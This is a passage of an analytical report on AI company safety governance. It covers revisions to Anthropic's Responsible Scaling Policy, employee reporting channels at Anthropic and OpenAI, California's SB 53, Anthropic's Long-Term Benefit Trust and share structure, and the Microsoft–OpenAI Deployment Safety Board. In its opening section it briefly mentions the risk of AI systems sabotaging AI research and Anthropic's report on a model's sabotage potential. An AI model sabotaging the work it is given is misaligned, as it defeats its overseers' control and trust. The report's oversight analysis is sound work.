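The second change, in version 2.2, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by putting "sophisticated" insiders out of scope. Anthropic defined this group by access rather than skill. It included anyone who had standing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees who had no such access and could not request it. Besides its argument about the weapons risk, Anthropic said that the danger from AI doing AI research came mostly from sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

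The timing invites suspicion because version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic's models still needed only the weaker ASL-2 protections, and the company activated ASL-3 before the end of the month. The chief executive and the RSO were responsible for proposing amendments and would also decide whether the company's security met the amended standard.

This may be innocent, since engineers read a standard most closely when they are about to apply it, and so are most likely to notice then that a requirement serves little purpose. But that is also when a company has the most to gain from deleting a requirement it cannot meet. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt by publishing two assessments, one against the old wording and one against the new. If its security had passed both, there would have been little reason to object to the edit.

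The third change was the February 2026 rewrite. GovAI described a second reason, besides careless rivals, why Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could oblige the company to adopt very expensive protections or even to pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk.

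This comes close to admitting that the objection to self-judgement is correct. If the consequences of an honest answer tempt a company to give a dishonest one, the obvious remedies are to make those consequences less severe or to let someone else answer. Anthropic chose the first.

By that month, the old thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was one of those thresholds. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risk of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed both the threshold and that duty, leaving a higher threshold for AI that dramatically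 speeds up research. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage on the day of the finding, as it had promised when it released the previous model.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw important commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The 2023 version did include this warning, but only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. By version 2.2, Anthropic could consider lowering its protections if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government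 to regulate.

That warning was in a footnote, while the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protections was in the opening paragraph. GovAI accepted that the footnote made every commitment conditional in principle, but noted that many people had believed the pause was binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. Anthropic is partly responsible for this flattering misunderstanding because it let it stand for more than two years.

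GovAI nonetheless came to see the rewrite more favourably. It compared three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the footnote when the time came, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the last because it considered promises that a company will not keep worse than an honest account of its limits. It also valued the new Risk Reports, particularly because they cover models the public cannot use, but it worried that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

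A fourth option was to keep the thresholds and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed them. This would have dealt with Anthropic's second reason, because an outsider who would lose nothing from a pause has much less reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed. It would not have solved the problem of careless rivals.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious merely because it cannot reach them. Those goals are not binding, and the RSP's firmer commitments have no equivalent rule. Readers may also get less notice of changes to the policy, because Anthropic may now publish changes on the day they take effect, whereas under version 2.2 it had to publish the amended policy beforehand.

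## Channels for employees to report violations

Often only a company's own staff know that a team skipped a test, so some AI developers have set up channels for reporting such violations. Anthropic's noncompliance policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while OpenAI handles breaches of its Preparedness Framework under a general policy for raising concerns.

### One report at Anthropic

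Suppose again that an engineer at Anthropic knows her team skipped a test of the filters before a launch. Staff sometimes raise such questions in the company's chat channels. Since February 2026 she can also make an informal inquiry, under an update that Anthropic released to staff that month and posted publicly on 24 March. This helps because people who notice something odd often don't know whether it broke a rule. But whoever answers her has to interpret the policy, and if they wrongly tell her that no rule was broken, the matter could end before anyone investigates.

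Anthropic employees can file formal reports under their own names or anonymously. The company takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside platform, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. The policy also seems to let research partners and outside testing organisations file reports. In the early version of the process, employees could reach the platform from a personal device, even after leaving the company, and received a random password for logging back in to exchange messages.

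Anonymity won't protect her if only three people knew about the test. She then depends on Anthropic's promise to protect reporters from retaliation.

Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, to take proportionate corrective action if the report proves correct, and to document what it finds. The RSP doesn't name an investigator, so the RSO could end up investigating, even though he helped approve the launch.

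Anthropic's board hears about every report in a quarterly update, whether or not the company substantiates it. The Responsible Scaling Officer therefore can't keep a complaint from the directors just by rejecting it, although Anthropic doesn't promise to show them the complaint itself. The directors hear promptly only if the company decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. If an investigator finds that a team skipped a test but that the model's filters were good enough anyway, the directors might not learn of it for almost three months, while customers use the model.

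The public may never hear of a reported violation. Anthropic says it "may" notify the public of a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk, but it has no duty to do so.

### Who receives the report

Anthropic has changed the recipients as the policy has developed:

| Version | Usual recipient | Recipient if the report concerns the RSO |
|---|---|---|
| Early process, 2024 | The RSO, then Sam McCandlish | The board, whose contact was Daniela Amodei |
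| Policy of 4 December 2025 | The RSO, Jared Kaplan | The company's president, Daniela Amodei |
| RSP version 3.4, July 2026 | A choice that includes the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO | At least one member of the board |

A weakness of the early process was that an employee with a complaint about Dario Amodei, the chief executive, might hesitate to take it to his sister, Daniela Amodei. The December 2025 policy kept her as the alternative recipient, and its main improvement was that outsiders could read it.

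The present rules address two conflicts of interest. An engineer who doubts that the RSO, or someone whose career depends on him, will be fair about a decision he approved can report to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line. Having a board member receive reports makes it harder for management to suppress a complaint about the RSO himself.

Neither rule helps much when a report is about the chief executive. He is an executive who does not report to the RSO, and a board member can also be an executive. The RSP names no separate recipient for reports about him. Requiring one recipient to be a director with no management job would fix this.

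It is also unclear when a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO". The engineer's complaint is about her own team, but the RSO approved the launch. On a narrow reading, the complaint doesn't concern the RSO's conduct, so no director needs to receive it. If she knows the rules well enough, she can get around this by choosing another recipient or by including the RSO's approval in her complaint.

### OpenAI's two routes

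OpenAI's reporting policy covers concerns ranging from bribery to unsafe models. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed employees to a manager, HR, the legal department or an anonymous Integrity Line. In the 12 January 2026 version, OpenAI (2026) put its Compliance team in charge of the line and divided reports into two main kinds, misconduct and AI safety concerns.

OpenAI investigates misconduct much as other large companies do. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days.

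A safety concern gets a lighter review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. Compliance staff and subject experts ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that this is so, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The lighter route matters most here because OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern. Intentional violations of its safety policies, however, count as misconduct. A report about a required test that a team at OpenAI didn't run would go down the lighter route if the team forgot the test, but down the other if it skipped the test on purpose. The employee often won't know which happened, and somebody has to choose a route before anyone has investigated.

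A more basic problem is that Compliance could review whether the right people made a decision without anyone ruling on whether the decision broke OpenAI's framework. For example, if senior leaders knew a required test was missing and launched the model anyway, Compliance could conclude that the right people had decided with full information and close the case.

OpenAI justifies the lighter review by saying that safety questions require a lot of context and that people can disagree about them in good faith. This reasoning is fair when applied to how dangerous a model is, but much less persuasive when applied to whether a team ran a test.

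In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. The policy had grown from 3 pages to 13 and at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance because a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, not the person complaining. But it found that the policy offered no appeal, no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagreed with the outcome, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. Anthropic's rule on reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer is better on the last point, but its published policy covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy.

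Other developers have disclosed less. In a November 2025 survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic answered that they had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic published its policy a month later. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs, according to AIWI.

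### What California law adds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, including a failure to follow the framework it requires. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. Anthropic's RSP has no matching exception for an accused director. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not promise the monthly or quarterly updates, though the company may provide them in practice.

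The law guarantees this channel only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group could be a small safety team or a large share of the company, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other employees are still protected when they report a violation of the law to the government or a superior. Contractors lack this protection, even though AI companies often use them to test models.

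If a company punishes an employee covered by these rules, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Such a lawsuit is probably a better deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which the institute puts at no more than $10,000. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

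SB 53 leaves a serious gap for the engineer at Anthropic. It protects reports about the framework that the law requires, which is separate from the RSP, so it might not protect her if the skipped test broke only the RSP. AIWI noticed that Anthropic's policy describes reports of RSP breaches as legally protected, but had yet to establish the legal basis for this. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risks. If Anthropic had publicly claimed to have run the test, she might be protected for reporting the false claim rather than the breach.

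### How often employees use the channels

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many reports it receives, how many it substantiates or what it does about them. AIWI says Anthropic informally gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, some information on use of its channel as part of a review of the RSP. When Anthropic disclosed four lapses in October 2024, it did not say whether an employee had reported any of them. The company has since promised to monitor how well it follows its reporting policy, including through outside reviews, but it has not promised to publish the results.

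Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because a year without reports could mean that nobody broke the rules or that nobody dared to complain. Suppose that four employees know about a breach and that each has a 20% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

> 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

If fear of retaliation halves each person's chance to 10%, this falls to 34%. The company would receive fewer reports and look more compliant, even though it had as many breaches as before. AIWI therefore suggests that companies also track how many reporters suffer retaliation and how many choose to stay anonymous, since a high share of anonymous reporters may show that staff don't trust the channel.

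Experience in other industries gives employees some reason for fear. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, involved people who had first reported internally. Internal reporting is common, though, so a high share is to be expected. AIWI also gives a figure of 75% for internal reporting among successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally would suffer retaliation about six times as often as those who did not:

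> (95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) = 6.3

The two figures don't describe the same population, and some people may go to the SEC because they have already faced retaliation, so the true ratio could be much lower. But there is reason to expect some difference, since an employer can't punish a complaint it doesn't know about.

### Speaking publicly

An employee who distrusts the internal channel can go to the authorities or speak publicly, but a contract can make speaking publicly expensive. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after public criticism.

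That June, a group including former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements against people who criticise how they handle risk. The group also wanted an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounted that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and that it published its policy on raising concerns a few months later.

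Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, the person who signs it may still raise safety concerns and disclose that the clause exists. Allowing disclosure addresses the problem at OpenAI, where people who had signed non-disparagement agreements could not easily explain their silence.

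The promise covers criticism but not confidential evidence. An engineer could tell the public that her team skipped a test, but she might break a separate agreement by publishing the records that prove it, and without those records her accusation is easy to dismiss. OpenAI protects reports to government authorities and lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

Neither of the two best-known departures of 2026 was about a specific breach. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. He told Mills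 (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would later lead it to skip steps in its oversight.

Coxon therefore had little to put in a noncompliance report. A company can keep every promise in its framework and still be reckless if the promises are too weak, and a channel for reporting violations does not cover that complaint. His public posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

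Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and does not appear to have issued a formal reply since. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied in a personal capacity. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A senior employee could evidently say this in public without resigning first, but it is harder to tell whether a junior employee would feel as free to do so.

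Within a month, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he was well placed to notice if the company broke its framework. However, in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

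OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Robinson's objection that the company makes its improvements after failures. OpenAI's internal policy does allow for a complaint like his, since its definition of a safety concern includes gaps in the launch process. But the company's own employees would have to decide whether its whole approach to launches was sound.

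## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to balance profit against the public good at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trust has much more power to decide who sits on the board than to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

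### Trustees who serve a purpose

The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve an aim rather than particular people. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for particular people, such as a dead man's children, who can sue if the trustees misuse it.

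Humanity can't sue to enforce the trust, so the trust's designers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The trustees may one day have to make decisions that either of them dislikes.

The trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The share gives the trust no claim on the company's profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder matters.

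The trust has seats for five trustees. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that Anthropic's founders helped select the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told him that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

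Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined the trust, Anthropic said the trustees elect new members "in consultation with Anthropic". The company can't impose a trustee, but it can object to a candidate before the trustees vote.

By late October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members were Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who had joined that month. The membership changes quickly. Anthropic had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, when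 an earlier trustee stepped down, but he was not among the four Lichtenberg named.

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. This puts them in a better position to judge a launch impartially than the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

### From one director to four

At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The designers planned for the number to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

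The trust was slow to use this power. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings a year later. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in early 2026. Anthropic did not say that the trust had chosen Liddell, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) infers that it did because the other seats were already accounted for.

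Narasimhan's arrival in April 2026 gave the trust's appointees a majority for the first time. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Its appointees had therefore been a majority of the sitting directors for only about five weeks by that date.

The empty seat matters because the company charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's directors wanted to delay a launch and the others did not, a full board would vote 4–3 for the delay. With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote would be 3–3, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee, could break the tie in favor of launching.

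The trustees could solve this problem by appointing someone. The fault lies in how they have used their power, but the effect on a close vote is the same as if the power itself were inadequate.

Even a full board might not do what the trustees want, because directors have their own legal duties. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's public purpose. A director chosen by the trust could sincerely conclude that a launch the trustees dislike strikes the right balance. The trustees could replace that director but could not vote in the director's place.

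### Powers over safety decisions

The trust's role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is separate from its power to choose directors. The RSP gives it the following rights:

- Anthropic must brief the trust regularly.
- Anthropic must consult the trust about amendments to the policy.
- The trust approves external reviewers.
- The trust may request an external review.
- The trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

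Most of these rights let the trust get information or give advice. The power to approve reviewers is stronger. If the trustees can reject a candidate, they can stop the company from picking a sympathetic reviewer, provided they know enough about the field to recognise one.

Only the last right lets the trustees veto a decision to proceed, and it applies in a narrow case. They have no stated veto over an ordinary release.

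The trust's narrow veto is less secure than its power over directors because the veto is part of the RSP, which the board can amend without the trustees' consent. In principle, the board could remove the veto just before the trust was going to use it. The trustees' best protection would be their own directors, who could defeat the amendment if all four seats were filled and all four voted together, but one seat is vacant.

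The RSP also gives the trust no role in ruling on breaches. The trustees might hear about a possible breach in a briefing, but nobody has to ask them whether it broke the policy.

Suppose Anthropic releases a model, and the trustees later read the Risk Report and decide the model's filters are too weak. They can advise the company to withdraw the model or request an external review. If the executives refuse to act, the trustees can appeal to the directors. If the directors also refuse, the trustees can replace the directors they elect, and the new majority could order the withdrawal or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors is a real power, but it is slow and so drastic that the trustees would probably save it for an emergency.

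Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before certain other actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. loops presumed that the purpose is to let the trust intervene through its directors. By that reasoning, the trustees also need advance notice to stop a bad release, but the RSP doesn't guarantee them any.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. Frazier saw nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gave the board the decision on whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

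### The founders' share

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. The registration statement that Anthropic had filed the month before, known as an S-1, set out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
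| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their stake in the company would. Lichtenberg reported that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of the company. That implies about 17 billion shares in total, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but control more than half of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked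 its shareholders to approve this arrangement before the offering.

A majority of the founders who remain in the group decides how to vote the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal, the founders' votes divide the same way and the proposal passes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three founders remain, two of them could control the share.

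The founders can't use this share to choose the trust's four directors, but it effectively lets them choose the other three. Before the offering, investors with voting preferred stock elected one of those three. The change therefore shifted power from investors to the founders, while the trust kept its seats.

This helps safety by preventing shareholders who want faster growth from voting out the founders' directors. The drawback is that shareholders who think the founders are reckless can't remove those directors either, which leaves the trust as the only outside body with a direct say in who sits on the board.

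Because the trust controls most board seats, the stock exchange Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules about independent committees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. She also chairs the board. The trust was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has allowed an executive onto a committee that would normally be independent.

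The board's safety and risk committee is more encouraging, because its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, do not work for Anthropic. Both apparently owe their seats to the trust. However, under the RSP, only the board and the trust can vote on a Risk Report that relies on competitors' risks, so the committee can't settle the most serious cases alone.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic explained in 2023 that it had designed the trust so that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajorities would grow as the trust gained board seats, because the company expected to need fewer corrections with experience.

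There is a good argument for some way to override the trustees, who choose their own successors and lose no money if the company fails. Without one, nobody else could easily correct them if they became incompetent or a faction took over the trust. Most institutions that choose their own members carry this risk, and an override limits the damage.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, thought the failsafe might leave the trust with very little power. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. He concluded that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

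The trust's power depends partly on how many votes stockholders need to override it. A 95% threshold would be almost impossible to reach, while the founders and a few large investors might quickly gather two-thirds. Without seeing the override rules, an outsider can't tell whether the trust is a powerful institution or a committee that stockholders could easily overrule.

When loops examined the company's charter in October 2026, it gave stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops therefore concluded that the way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The charter also implied that the trust had signed a separate voting agreement, which loops said might restrict which directors the trust could appoint.

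Anthropic has now dealt with part of this complaint. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 came with 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement. Critics had asked for the trust agreement for years, and Anthropic released it only when it wanted to sell shares to the public, but outsiders can now read its terms.

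The agreement has been published, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust. Stein-Perlman had feared that investors would get rid of the trust to protect their profits. This override poses a different threat, because the founders include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, whose safety decisions the trust is supposed to check.

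The founders need employees' help to overrule the trustees, which is a meaningful safeguard. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might refuse to help if the trustees had stopped a dangerous launch. Employees also know more than outside shareholders about how the company behaves.

But employees are not neutral, because their careers, and often their savings, depend on Anthropic, and they would be voting on a proposal from their own bosses. They vote through Class E stock, which they lose if they leave to join a rival. Staff can also be more loyal to a chief executive than to the people overseeing him. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an employee revolt helped bring him back within four days.

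Stokel-Walker thought that changing Anthropic's structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree. That is probably true under normal circumstances. But the founders would be most likely to try it when the trust had blocked something they badly wanted, and employees who wanted the same thing might then be easier to persuade.

The trust should matter more as the founders leave. Its Class T share does not expire, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the founders' share is gone. The board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower and harder. If someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission acquires the Class T share, the directors will still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

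This plan suits a company that expects its hardest decisions to come decades from now. Mowshowitz also reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's core business strategy is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that strategy fails. Under that strategy, Anthropic may face its most dangerous choices while the founders are still in charge.

### The precedent of Ben & Jerry's

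The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's tried a similar arrangement when Unilever bought it in 2000. The two companies agreed that it would keep an independent board to protect its social mission. The board's independent members would choose their successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, while Unilever controlled finances and operations.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever disagreed and the next year sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company that wanted to keep selling there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal while the case went on, and the two sides settled.

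The board and Unilever were soon in court again. The board accused Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza and of removing the brand's chief executive without the consultation it had promised. Unilever disputed the accusations. In December 2025 Unilever's ice cream business became a separate company, Magnum. That month Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that made the independent board's chair ineligible to continue.

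Unilever and Magnum could get around the independent board without abolishing it, by using their control over assets, staff and the rules for membership. In a dispute with the trust, Anthropic's executives could similarly listen to its advice and launch anyway, or rewrite the part of the RSP that gives the trust a veto.

The trust nevertheless has much more power than the Ben & Jerry's board, which was responsible for one brand inside a company that other people ran. The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. If the executives ignored it, it could try to replace the directors who employ them, without having to persuade a judge first. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting how a dispute might begin than who would win it.

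A 2026 academic paper comparing the trust with the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the paper described Anthropic's structure as the better model but concluded that it had not resolved the tension between profit and mission. The paper noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. It came out before Anthropic published its plans for the founders' share.

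### Whether the trustees would act

A trust with strong powers is of little use if its members don't recognise a danger or don't want to confront the company. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Good character may not be enough, since these trustees would also have to understand evidence about the most advanced AI models.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic says the trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but the four trustees in October 2026 had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, who left in 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

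The trustees' backgrounds matter less when they choose directors. Bernanke ran a central bank through a financial crisis and Stubbs advises the US government on national security, so both know something about institutions under pressure. But if Anthropic asked the trust to approve a Risk Report because its rivals were just as dangerous, the trustees would have to judge a technical argument written by the people who wanted to proceed. They could request an external review and would probably need one.

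Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said when he left the trust that he was impressed by how well Anthropic's commitment to safety had lasted as the company grew. He had seen more of the company than most outsiders. But departing trustees usually praise a company in its press releases, and his statement doesn't show how the trust acts when it disagrees with the executives.

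Such disagreements are hard to see from outside. If the trustees privately persuade Amodei to delay a model by a month, the public sees only a later release. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a trust that is very good at persuasion from one that never objects to anything.

The trustees could show the difference by publishing their advice. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress towards its mission, closes with about two pages of commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, and the trustees could use their pages to list their disagreements with the company and what it did in response.

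## OpenAI's approval board and directors, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic's trust has not yet come into open conflict with the company's executives, as OpenAI's directors did in November 2023. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but lost the conflict and he was reinstated. Some of their distrust of him concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. These disputes predate OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and were about a simpler rule that certain models needed a review before release.

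### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021, two years into a partnership in which OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers. In an update for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the companies had jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or use in a further product. Staff documented for the board how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, with outside testing "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product.

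The board's review was a serious procedure for 2021, when no AI developer had a published safety framework. But OpenAI and Microsoft both stood to gain from a release, so neither was a neutral check on the other. They do not appear to have published a list of the board's members, and without one outsiders can't tell who appointed the members or who could remove them. Microsoft's description of the board left unclear what would happen if it refused to approve a release. Former directors and employees have since described its approval as a requirement.

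### The test in India

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) then reported that people in India seemed to have used the same chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This statement doesn't identify the model Indian users were talking to in 2022, though it may well be true of 2020.

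In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had tested the then-unreleased GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Microsoft at first denied the allegation, which Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed that month. Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker. By that account, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

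If so, the breach was mainly Microsoft's, and the joint board could do little because Microsoft didn't wait for its answer. OpenAI could object, but insisting was awkward because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

OpenAI itself failed afterwards, when Altman did not tell its directors about the test. One of them, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee.

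Microsoft's 2023 update named GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed. This could be accurate, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch in March 2023. But most readers would have assumed that the review came before any member of the public used the model.

### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, later learned that the board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

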